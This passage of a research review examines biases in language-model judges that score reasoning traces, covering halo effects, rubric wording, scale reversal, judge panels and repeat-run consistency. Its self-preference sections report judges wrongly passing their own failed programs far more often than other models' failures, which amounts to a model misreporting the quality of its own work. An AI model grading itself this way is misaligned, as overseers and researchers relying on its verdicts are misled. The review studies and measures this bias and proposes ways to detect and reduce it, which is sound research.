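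High correlations between criteria are a warning sign of a halo effect, but they don't prove one. The judge in *Brittlebench* (2026) rated reasoning traces on several dimensions from 0 to 100, and all the dimensions correlated at 0.9 or more, even though the researchers had removed the model's final answer from each trace. They ended up using only the overall score. A halo effect could explain the correlations, but so could real differences in quality, because a trace that is good in one respect is often good in others.

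Sunkavalli tried to separate the two explanations statistically, by removing the part of each score that overall essay quality explained and correlating what was left. When the judges scored the English essays on the same traits as the trained raters, they showed less halo than the raters did. The median judge had a halo of 0.19 on one set, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two raters, and 0.37 on the other, against 0.53 and 0.59. An initial comparison had shown more halo in the judges (0.26 against 0.15), but it used Portuguese essays for the judges and English ones for the raters. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

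Scoring each criterion in a separate call seems to reduce halo effects. In Sunkavalli's test with six cheaper judges, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared joint and separate scoring on three criteria with 1-to-5 scales. For three Qwen3 judges, the two methods gave the same three scores on only 41% of responses, although the judges were almost perfectly consistent when they repeated the same method. This shows that the format affects the scores, but not which format is more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls in its main runs to avoid halo effects, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tells the judge to score only the requested criterion.

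A wrong answer can influence the planning score even when the judge grades planning and execution in separate calls, because the judge still reads the whole trace unless the researcher hides the execution.

### Testing for a halo effect with one inserted slip

A researcher can measure the leak by editing traces and seeing which scores move. The starting point is a trace with no execution errors, confirmed by running the program, and a plan that people agree is sound. For the question about f(10), the edited versions could be:

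| Version | Edit | Final answer | Planning score should | Execution score should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | Same steps in different words | −7 | Stay | Stay |
| Slip that changes the answer | 3 − 10 = 7 | 7 | Stay | Fall |
| Harmless slip | 16 × 2 = 34, while ruling out the other branch | −7 | Stay | Fall |
| Worse plan | Assumes r = 3 without a reason | −7 | Fall | Stay |

The judge scores the original trace and each edited version in separate calls, without being told that they are related. Suppose that, averaged over many traces, a slip that changes the answer lowers the execution score by 1.5 points and the planning score by 0.6, while rewording lowers the planning score by 0.1. The leak into planning is then 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 points, a third of the drop in execution. If a slip that doesn't change the answer leaves the planning score unchanged, the judge is probably lowering that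 score because the answer is wrong, not because of the slip itself.

The version with the worse plan guards against a judge that gives every plan a 5, which would otherwise pass.

If an edit introduces a slip that sets r = 4, the trace has to continue to 4 − 10 = −6, because leaving −7 at the end would add a second error. The slip should also be a plain arithmetic error, so that nobody could reasonably call it a planning mistake. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, human annotators confirmed what each edit had changed, and the models that wrote, checked and judged the edits came from three different families. If the change in planning score has a standard deviation of one point, 100 traces are enough to estimate the average change to within about 0.2 points.

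The test should include long loops as well as short programs, because a judge that detects an execution error in a three-line trace may miss it in a three-hundred-line trace. If the execution score does not fall, a steady planning score is not evidence that the judge distinguishes planning from execution.

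## Experiments that change who wrote the answer

A judge may also score a trace differently depending on which model wrote it. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own or its model family's output higher than the output deserves. High scores for its own work don't by themselves show self-preference, because a strong model's answers may be better.

### Measuring self-preference

One way to separate bias from good judgement is to look only at failures, meaning work that a test has shown to be wrong. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 30 of 100 of its own failures and 20 of 100 failures by unrelated models. Better quality can't justify the higher pass rate for its own work, because all 50 passes are mistakes. The ratio is 30% ÷ 20% = 1.5, so the judge is 50% more likely to make this mistake when the work is its own. A judge that passed 30 of each would be lenient, but its ratio would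 be 1, which indicates no bias toward its own work on this measure.

These samples are too small to establish whether the 10-point gap is real, since its 95% interval runs from about −2 to 22 points. A study would need roughly 300 failures of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a gap of this size.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used this ratio to test twelve models from five families. Each model produced answers and judged all the models' answers against yes/no rubric items. They chose two benchmarks on which a program can check whether an answer satisfies each item. IFEval has 541 prompts with checkable instructions, such as using no commas. They also took 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and turned each of 5,685 hidden tests into an item on whether the program passes it. To answer without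 running the program, a judge in effect has to simulate it.

The table shows how often each judge wrongly passed a failed test on LiveCodeBench. The last column compares failures by the judge's relatives, excluding the judge itself, with failures by unrelated models.

| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Own-model ratio | Family ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 11.91 |
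| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 8.95 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 | 1.41 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 1.62 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | 1.70 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.9% | 9.0% | 1.54 | 1.27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 30.4% | 28.1% | 1.08 | 1.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | 1.04 |
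| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 1.18 |

Six judges were more than 50% more likely to pass their own failures than other models', and for eight the own-model ratio was clearly above 1. The ratio exaggerates differences between judges because it depends heavily on how rarely a judge passes other models' failures. GPT-5's ratio is 15 times Maverick's, but its gap is 36 percentage points and Maverick's is 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so high accuracy does not rule out self-preference.

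On IFEval the effect was much weaker. Eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but none exceeded 1.47 and only two were statistically significant. Strong models produced few failures to study. GPT-5, for example, failed only 32 items and, as the judge, wrongly passed seven of them.

An earlier study of code found almost no self-preference. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models write Java and Python functions and then judge their own, each other's and human programmers' code, and compared the verdicts with test results. Only GPT-4-turbo overrated its own code more than other models' code, and the effect was negligible. But these judges could barely distinguish correct code from incorrect code. GPT-4-turbo, the best of them, judged half of the incorrect Java functions to be correct, and its kappa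 with the test results was 0.21.

All the judges appeared to underrate human code, but this does not establish a general preference for machine-written code, because the researchers had kept only human solutions that passed the tests. Any mistake a judge made on these correct programs counted as underrating. The models' code included many failures, which a judge could overrate.

### Problems the judge cannot solve

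A judge may be poor at grading any answer to a problem it got wrong, not just its own answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by repeating four earlier experiments with an added control. In each experiment, the judge chose between its own inferior answer and a better one. The control replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question.

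On a set of Python problems, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong programs an average 38.7% chance of being the better answer and other models' wrong programs about 30%, so only about 9 percentage points were specific to its own work. Across all the experiments, this control removed about 90% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Some bias remained, particularly in larger Qwen2.5 models.

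This explanation probably accounts for part of GPT-5's ratio of 20, but not all of it. When Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed, GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own program. The researchers also grouped programs by how often all twelve judges misjudged them. Five groups contained failures by GPT-5, and its ratio was 0 in the easiest of these and between 7 and 15 in the other four. GPT-oss-120B's ratio ranged from 0 to 8.36 across the groups, with no steady trend from easy to hard.

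Even with these controls, if GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote a program, it may misread the problem in the same way when it judges that program. Another model's program could fail the same test for a different reason, which GPT-5 would detect. GPT-5's scores would then wrongly favour its own program even if it had no preference for its own writing, and hiding the author or rewriting the text would not help.

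### Recognition, familiarity and labels

Soon after researchers began using language models as judges, they noticed that the models tended to favour their own answers. Zheng and colleagues reported this "self-enhancement" bias in 2023, and Koo and colleagues listed it among several biases of model judges that year. Two explanations followed in 2024. Panickssery and colleagues found that models better at recognising their own news summaries also favoured them more. Wataoka and colleagues instead proposed that judges prefer familiar text, meaning text with low perplexity, which the model can easily predict.

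Later tests partly support both explanations. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models whether they had written each program. The self-preference ratio was 1.88 for programs that a judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. Familiarity explained less of the results. The ratio was still 1.48 among the quarter of programs that judges found easiest to predict, although comparing programs of similar familiarity should have removed the effect if familiarity fully explained it.

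Familiarity seems to matter more when the judge and the writer are different models from the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four families of older open models, and no model judged its own output. Answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to that judge, word for word. Adjusting for predictability in a statistical model shrank the family effect by 61%. The authors do not treat the 61% as the share of the effect that familiarity causes, since a text can be easy to predict because it is good. They did not test code or mathematics.

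Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from the same 200 ready-made sentences. The models then judged the selections. With no author shown, self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for selection quality and judge severity, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The judges then saw selections labelled "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. The "own" label raised scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a 7-point scale, whether or not it was true.

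Naming the actual models, by contrast, slightly reduced self-preference in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026). Eight recent models answered 620 medical questions, and each ranked all eight answers to every question. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did, and showing the models' names reduced this gap by 0.09 positions. So a judge can favour its own work without a label, but labelling an answer "yours" can add to the bias. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) found that judges of software also change their verdicts on identical code in response to cues in the prompt, including self-enhancement cues. Removing such labels from traces takes almost no effort.

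Ansari and colleagues also show that how much a judge appears to favour itself depends on the measure. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also put it first overall. Qwen 3.8 27B beat only 18.8% of competitors in its own rankings, yet it still placed its answers 0.32 positions higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a 0-to-5 scale but ranked them 2.22 positions higher, probably because it marks all answers severely and its own less so. Doctors had not yet reviewed the answers, so the study shows that judges rate their own answers more favourably than other judges do, but it can't show which judges are right.

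### Panels of judges

As a remedy, Pombal and colleagues took the majority verdict of a panel made up of the largest judge from each model family. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's programs and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet's. On IFEval, none of the changes was statistically significant.

The remaining 4.18 cannot come from GPT-5's vote alone, because a majority of five needs at least two judges from other families. Some of GPT-5's errors must therefore be hard for all the judges to detect. The judges also agreed more than chance would predict on tests that every program had failed, so they tended to pass the same wrong programs. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured shared errors directly on another task. Its nine judges were all wrong on 5.1% of items, and the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes.

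How to choose the panel's members is less clear. Pombal and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to using accurate judges, and a little to using judges from several model families. But they ran their regression on the members' individual ratios instead of the panel's votes, and panels with more accurate members had higher average ratios. The regression therefore does not show that accurate judges make a panel less biased.

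A panel of judges can also serve as the reference when there is no answer key. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, has 48,562 yes/no items written by people, many of them subjective. Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's scores with the majority vote of five judges and subtracted the judge's average severity. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points and Gemma 3 4B by 10.9. Gemma 3 4B was the smallest and least accurate judge, so its result is a poor guide to what a frontier model would do. It also overrated the two larger models in its family, by 8.5 and 5.8 points. The two Llama models, by contrast, were less likely to pass their own failures than the failures of unrelated models.

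Asking the judge to reason longer is a less dependable remedy. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reported that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues controlled for difficult questions, they found inconsistent effects, and the bias seemed to increase in Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues saw no reduction on IFEval when they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet.

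### Self-preference in code tracing

None of these experiments had judges score planning and execution in code-simulation traces. The LiveCodeBench results come closest, and they suggest that execution scores could be biased even though every step has a right answer. The risk of bias is greatest when the judge and the graded model are the same model or come from the same family.

Training can similarly link models from different families. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour "student" models trained on data generated by the judge or a related model. Many code-simulation studies fine-tune a small model on a stronger model's traces. If the stronger model is also the judge, part of any improvement in the planning score may come from the student learning to write like the judge. Vashishtha and colleagues used o4-mini to judge Qwen models, which are from a different family, but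 a study should also report which model wrote the training traces.

For execution, a researcher can use the interpreter to measure the bias. The researcher collects traces in which at least one step contradicts the program states, some written by the judge's own model and some by unrelated models, and compares how often the judge gives a 5 to each group. Traces in the two groups should be similar in length, because the ratio on LiveCodeBench rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own answers to 5.32 for the longest.

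Inserting errors into correct traces could help to identify why a judge favours its own traces. For example, a researcher could change the same 11 to a 10 in correct traces by both models. The judge did not make this mistake, so a shared misreading of the program cannot explain why it would miss the error more often in its own trace. If the judge favours its own traces only when the errors are natural, it is probably repeating its own misunderstandings, whereas style or recognition is a more likely cause if it also favours them when the errors are inserted.

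Planning scores have no such key. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) offers one approach, which is to subtract a trusted "gold" score from the judge's score, so that a better answer does not count as bias. For planning, the gold scores would have to come from people. A cheaper check is to swap the judges. Suppose models A and B both write traces and both judge them, with these average planning scores:

| Judge | A's traces | B's traces |
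|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| B | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Judge A gives all the traces lower scores than judge B does, so its lower scores for its own traces don't rule out a bias towards them. A scores its own traces 0.6 points higher than B's, while B scores the two sets equally. That 0.6-point gap depends on the judge, not the traces. It could mean that A is biased towards its own traces, that B is biased towards its own, or both. Scores from an unrelated judge or a person would help to decide.

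### A rubric that favours its author's way of reasoning

Changing the judge would not remove a bias in the rubric. The 1-to-5 planning anchors reward solving backward for the hidden variable and give enumeration a 1. A model that habitually tries every value will therefore score lower than one that habitually writes equations, even when both methods are certain to find the answer. If someone writing a rubric bases the perfect plan on how they would solve the problem, the rubric will favour models that reason the same way. If a language model writes the rubric, related models might benefit.

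None of the experiments described here tests this argument. Ansari and colleagues found about the same self-preference with and without a rubric (1.22 and 1.26 positions), but their criteria were general qualities such as accuracy and completeness, which do not require a particular method. The favoured strategy may also deserve its higher score, because it carries over to larger problems.

A test would need to grade the same traces with two rubrics. One would have a top anchor that describes solving an equation, and the other would accept any method certain to find every valid value. If the equation-writing model leads under the first rubric but not the second, its advantage came from the first rubric's wording. Judges from five model families could apply the first rubric faithfully, agree with one another, and still reproduce that advantage.

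## Experiments that change the rubric

A researcher can measure a rubric's influence by keeping the graded text the same and changing only the judge's instructions. If the new rubric means the same as the old one, the scores should differ only by random variation. In the experiments in this section, judges graded summaries, essays, chatbot answers and the work of coding agents, not code-simulation traces. Most of the experiments used numerical scales or yes/no items like those in a planning and execution rubric.

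### Order, labels and reference answers

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) describe using a judge to score a financial advice assistant. When they added one example of a 4-point answer to the judge's prompt, the scores of unrelated answers shifted.

They then tested five judges on four benchmarks. The standard prompt described five score levels, listed from 1 to 5. The altered prompts listed the levels in a different order, used letters (E to A) or Roman numerals instead of numbers, or added a reference answer labelled as worth 5. The judges ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness by making a model choose its most likely next word. The table shows the share of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 answers in which each question has its own rubric.

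| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 24.2% | 28.6% | 46.2% | 31.0% |
| Levels in random order | 22.6% | 30.9% | 26.1% | 34.9% | 28.0% |
| Letters for numbers | 18.2% | 19.9% | 25.1% | 30.5% | 25.4% |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 19.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| Reference answer worth 5 | 45.5% | 39.0% | 37.6% | 36.5% | 35.4% |

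Most of the changes were small. When the levels ran from 5 to 1, GPT-4o's scores changed by an average of 0.29 points across all answers, so the change averaged about 1.2 points among the scores that changed.

The reference answer had the largest effect on four of the five judges. Unlike order and labels, it gives the judge new information about what a top answer looks like, so some of the changes may have been improvements. Li and colleagues compared each altered prompt with a single run of the standard one, and some scores would have changed even if the same prompt had been run again.

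Vashishtha and colleagues list their planning anchors from 5 down to 1. Someone who reuses them in ascending order could get different scores from the same judge on the same traces.

### Reversing the numbers

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, did measure how much scores change by themselves. They tested seven judges on five benchmarks, which gives 35 combinations. Each judge scored every answer twice with a normal scale and once with a reversed one, on which 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor. The researchers converted the reversed scores by subtracting them from 6 (or from 11 on the one benchmark with a ten-point scale). They then calculated

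deficit = agreement between the two normal runs − agreement between a normal run and the reversed run

The effect of reversing the scale is clear only when compared with how often a judge agrees with itself when nothing changes. Even at temperature 0, two identical runs gave different scores to between 2% and 36% of the answers, depending on the judge and the benchmark. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 had similar agreement between the normal and reversed scales, at 80.8% and 81.9%. But two runs on the normal scale agreed 97.7% of the time for Gemma and only 86.2% for GPT-5.4, so the reversal lowered agreement by 17 percentage points for Gemma and only 4 for GPT-5.4.

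The deficit was above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations and exceeded 2 points in 30. In 25 of those, the 95% interval was also entirely above zero. Larger models sometimes did worse. The 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had bigger deficits than the 27-billion version on four of the five benchmarks.

Reversal also changed how the models ranked. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on BiGGen Bench, the rankings from the two directions had a correlation of only 0.286. For two of the seven judges, a different model ranked first.

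A scale where 1 is best is unusual, so judges probably make mistakes on it that they would not make on an ordinary one. The deficits are therefore a poor estimate of the error in a normal 1-to-5 rubric, though they do show that the numbers influence the scores.

For six of the seven judges, the deficit on SummEval was smallest for consistency (whether a summary's claims match the source) and largest for coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge is less sensitive to the numbers when it can check a criterion against something. If so, execution scores should be more stable than planning scores, especially when the judge has the program states. But GPT-5.4 had its largest deficit on consistency, and safety was one of the most affected criteria on BiGGen Bench even though its rules were fairly explicit.

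The study also gives indirect evidence about anchors. BiGGen Bench describes every score level, while the prompts for JudgeBench and RewardBench label only the ends of the scale. The largest deficit was 24 points on BiGGen Bench, 16 on JudgeBench and 22 on RewardBench. Describing every level therefore did not prevent the deficit, but the graded answers also differed between benchmarks, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of anchors.

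As a remedy, Kim and colleagues suggest averaging a normal score with a converted reversed score. This raised accuracy in 17 of 21 cases on the three benchmarks with a known better answer. Most of the gain may come from having a second score. The researchers also compared the mixed average with two normal runs and with two reversed runs in 20 cases, and it never clearly beat both. A researcher who can collect two scores per trace therefore has little reason to reverse the scale for one of them.

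### Range, format and sign

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five recent models score the political leaning of news sentences, the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of online comments. They used 16 scales, which had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, allowed only whole numbers or also decimals, and did or did not include negative numbers. To compare the scales, they converted every score to a range from 0 to 1:

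(score − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

A 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes (4 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.75. The range from 0 to 1 was also divided into equal thirds: low, middle and high. The table shows the results when two scales differed in only one respect.

| Difference between the scales | Average shift in score | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers or decimals | 0.098 | 19.2% |
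| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| With or without negative numbers | 0.085 | 20.3% |

Rounding makes some of this shift unavoidable. A model whose real estimate is 0.3 must give 0.5 if the scale offers only 0, 0.5 and 1. If estimates were spread evenly, rounding would shift scores by an average of 0.125 on a 3-point scale and 0.0125 on a 21-point scale. The observed shifts between decimals and whole numbers were 0.146 and 0.078, so rounding could explain most of the shift on the short scale but very little on the long one. The observed shifts also include ordinary variation between runs, because Jo and colleagues, unlike Kim and colleagues, did not subtract a baseline.

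The effect was much larger for toxicity, where 29% to 40% of the comments changed category, than for sentiment, where 8% to 10% of the reviews did. Toxicity runs from none to a lot, whereas sentiment runs between two opposites. On scales with negative numbers, the models seemed to treat 0 as "not toxic" even though it was the midpoint. Execution is more like toxicity, because a trace can have no mistakes or many, so a scale from −2 to +2 would be a poor choice.

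Jo and colleagues also compared a plain prompt with a rubric that broke each quality into several dimensions. The rubric changed the two measures of sensitivity by no more than 0.007. Both prompts labelled the scale in the same way, so the comparison tests the effect of detailed criteria, not of anchors. The result suggests that explaining good execution in more detail would not by itself make the scores independent of the scale.

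For the same reason, converting scores to a common range does not make them comparable. Oota and colleagues scored plans from 0 to 3, and Vashishtha and colleagues scored planning from 1 to 5. Even if both had used the same judge on the same traces, a 2 on the first scale would not reliably match a 3.7 on the second.

### Predicting the verdict from the rubric alone

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge's verdict can be predicted from the wording of a rubric item alone. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, decided whether answers from four other small models met yes/no items. About 43,000 of the items came from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations. The researchers trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the items' text, without the conversations or the answers. It scored above 0.5 on standard measures of classification,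 and sometimes above 0.8, even after they adjusted for unequal numbers of passes and failures. They found a similar pattern with items for research questions.

This is not necessarily a fault in the judge. Weak models probably fail most items that ask for an exact drug dose, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable. In code simulation, weak models would likewise usually fail an item that asks for a variable's value after 200 passes of a loop.

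Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two further tests. In the first, another model wrote one answer that met a rubric item and one that violated it. The judge changed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the second, they kept the answer and reversed the item's meaning. The verdict changed for 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's.

These figures are stronger evidence of a problem than the classifier is, but they may exaggerate it. Suppose an item requires an answer to recommend a drug and the reversed item requires it to advise against the drug. An answer that never mentions the drug fails both, so the verdict should stay the same. A small language model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed answers and items, and a manual check may not have caught every such case. The judge is also far weaker than current models.

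In code simulation, a researcher could avoid this ambiguity by asking the grader, in separate calls, whether a trace takes the correct branch every time and whether it takes a wrong branch at least once. Exactly one of these should be true of any trace that states its branches, and the researcher can check which by running the code in an interpreter.

### One item per call or several

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested newer judges on yes/no items. They collected 2,458 items about long research reports and the records of coding agents, which include every message and tool call. Two groups of people labelled each item independently and agreed on 90.4%, with a kappa of 0.81. Their agreement was much higher than that of the teaching assistants who graded Java programs, partly because Peng and colleagues had removed items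 that were ambiguous or impossible to verify.

Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied items and its accuracy on unsatisfied ones. By this measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of 18 judges on the reports, with 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 did best on the coding records, with 89.4%. Judges often erred by accepting partial evidence as enough or by adding requirements that the item did not contain.

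The researchers then gave six of the judges several items in one call. On the research reports, the change in accuracy ranged from −6.5 to +2.3 points. On the coding records, every judge lost accuracy once a call contained four or five items. With five items per call, Kimi K2.6 lost 19.7 points and GLM-5.1 lost 35.4.

The size of these losses is uncertain because the experiment used a fifth of the data, which probably included only about 30 unsatisfied items for coding. GPT-OSS-120B lost 9.5 points with two items per call but gained 6.6 with three, which looks like chance. Still, losses this large across all six judges are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

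Length may explain the difference between the two tasks. The coding records averaged about 49,000 tokens and the reports about 7,000. Vashishtha and colleagues limited traces to 16,000 tokens, so most of their traces are probably closer in length to the reports. Scoring several execution items together may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly on short programs but more on long loops. The risk of a halo effect is a separate reason to score planning in its own call.

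Peng and colleagues also added a short instruction telling the judge to be strict and require explicit and complete evidence. On the coding records, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A prompt that improves one judge's accuracy can therefore reduce another's, so researchers who change the judge need to retest the wording.

### Locking the rubric

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, developed a method called RULERS that fixes the rubric before any grading starts. It has three stages:

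1. A language model turns the original rubric into a checklist of about 20 items, grouped by quality, with rules on what evidence each item needs. Software saves the checklist with a digital fingerprint, so that any later change is detectable, and uses the same version for every text.
2. The judge gives each item a 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present), and supplies short quotations as evidence. Software checks that the quotations appear where the judge located them. It then converts the item scores into a score for each quality. For example, four items with scores of 2, 2, 1 and 1 earn 6 of 8 possible points, or 75%, which is a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.
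3. A statistical model adjusts the results to the human scale, using 200 texts that people have scored.

RULERS had a higher quadratic kappa with human scores than all four other methods in 14 of the 16 combinations of judge and dataset. There were four judges and four datasets, which were two sets of essays, a set of summaries and a set of short texts generated from data. On one set of essays with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, RULERS reached a kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.46 when the judge only read the rubric and gave a score.

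That comparison favours RULERS because the other methods did not use the 200 human scores. When Hong and colleagues applied the same adjustment to the simple method, its kappa rose to 0.54. The adjustment therefore accounts for about a third of the gap on these essays and slightly more than half on the summaries and short texts.

The separate benefits of locking and quotation are harder to establish. On the same essays, kappa fell to 0.68 when either one was removed, but the drops were smaller than the standard errors of those results (0.045 and 0.041).

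Hong and colleagues also reworded the rubric and reversed the order of its levels. With GPT-4o-mini, agreement with human scores stayed fairly stable under RULERS but generally shifted more under methods that relied directly on the rubric's text. These results are compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that reordering the levels changed many scores.

Li and colleagues counted individual scores that changed, while Hong and colleagues measured agreement with people across a whole dataset. Many scores can move up or down by a point without much effect on overall agreement. The final adjustment can also hide a change in severity. If new wording makes the judge one point stricter on every text, an adjustment fitted to the stricter scores adds the point back.

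RULERS was also tested on fewer kinds of rubric change. Its reversed rubric listed the levels in the opposite order but kept 5 as the best score, so the test does not cover the reversed numbering used by Kim and colleagues or the different score ranges used by Jo and colleagues. Locking mainly prevents changes during a study, so the same wording is used for every model, but a different locked checklist might still give different scores.

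Checking quotations would be useful for code-simulation traces, but insufficient. It could confirm that a trace gives `total` as 10 after the third pass, but only the program's actual states show whether 10 is correct.

### Two rewritten execution criteria

The two versions below are more specific than the published execution criterion, which has no anchors. Both count a value as wrong only if it does not follow from the previous values in the trace, so that a single error is counted only once.

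The first version of the rubric has five anchored levels. A step is one choice of branch or one new value, including the reported answer. A step is missing if the program requires it but the trace doesn't cover it. The judge gives the highest score that applies.

| Execution score | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 5 | No step is wrong or missing. |
| 4 | Only one step is wrong or missing, or no more than 1 in 20. |
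| 3 | No more than 1 step in 5 is wrong or missing. |
| 2 | No more than half the steps are wrong or missing. |
| 1 | More than half the steps are wrong or missing. |

The second version has three yes/no items:

- **Branches:** does the trace take the correct branch at every condition? (The judge answers "not applicable" if the program has no conditions.)
- **Passes:** does the trace account for every pass of every loop, either one at a time or in a combined step that covers the right number of passes?
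- **Values:** is every value, including the reported answer, correct given the values before it?

The earlier loop that doubles `total` and adds `i` shows how the versions differ. The correct totals are 1, 4, 11 and 26.

| Totals in the trace | Mistake | Anchored score | Passes | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 10, 24 | One wrong sum | 4 | Yes | No |
| 1, 4, 10, 26 | Two wrong sums that cancel out | 2 | Yes | No |
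| 1, 4, 12 | Leaves out the third pass | 4 | No | Yes |

The anchored version separates one wrong sum from two but scores a wrong sum the same as a missing pass. The yes/no version does the opposite. Neither gives credit for the correct final answer in the second trace, which accuracy already measures.

The anchored version produces a single number that is easy to report beside a planning score. It also treats long traces more fairly than the published criterion, because 2 wrong steps in 200 earn the same 4 as 1 wrong step in 10. But the judge has to count the steps and the mistakes, and may miscount in a long trace. The cut-offs of 1 in 20 and 1 in 5 are arbitrary, so people would need to test them on real traces and revise them, as Shi and colleagues did with their anchors. The scale is still numerical, so the effects of order, range and direction still apply.

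**The yes/no version** identifies the type of mistake, and a program can check much of it. It also settles how to classify some ambiguous errors. For example, a trace of the While program `g` that assumes the program subtracts 5 in every pass has taken a wrong branch, so the mistake counts as an execution error. The main drawback is that a single slip fails an item, which puts long traces at a severe disadvantage. Even a model that gets 99% of its values right would usually fail the third item on a trace with 200 values. Asking the third question about each value separately and reporting the share that is correct would solve this, but it would take many more calls unless a program did the checking.

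The points about length follow from arithmetic, and the scores in the table follow from the wording. None of these studies used either version on code-simulation traces, so how well a judge would apply them is untested. Peng and colleagues' results make it likely that strong judges could answer the yes/no items fairly accurately, since each has a definite answer in the text. The evidence that a checklist gives better scores than a single rating is weaker. CheckEval, which Hong and colleagues compared with RULERS, uses a checklist without their adjustment to human scores. It agreed with people better than direct scoring did in only 9 of the 16 combinations.

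A researcher could test this directly, at little cost, by having the same judge score a few hundred traces with the published criterion and both new versions. The wrong steps in each trace would be known from the interpreter, and the best version would be the one whose scores most closely follow the true share of wrong steps. Running each version twice, and listing the anchored levels in both orders, would show how much of any difference comes from the wording rather than chance.

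## Scoring the same trace again, and what score error does to a comparison

A judge can give the same trace different scores under the same rubric. Its self-consistency is the degree to which it repeats its own scores. Measuring this requires only a second run, without an answer key or human graders.

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) had each of three open models judge the same material three times with the same prompts. On MT-Bench, the judge reads two chatbots' conversations and picks the better one or calls a tie. On SummaC, it decides whether a summary contradicts its source. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs.

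| Judge | MT-Bench | SummaC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.265 | 0.326 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.507 | 0.628 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.563 | 0.788 |

Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the MT-Bench cases. Its alpha of 0.563 is not much higher than the 0.478 among human raters. But the judges ran at a temperature of 0.6, which lets a model pick less likely words, so some of this variation came from that setting.

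### What temperature zero fixes

In principle, temperature 0 should make every run identical. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

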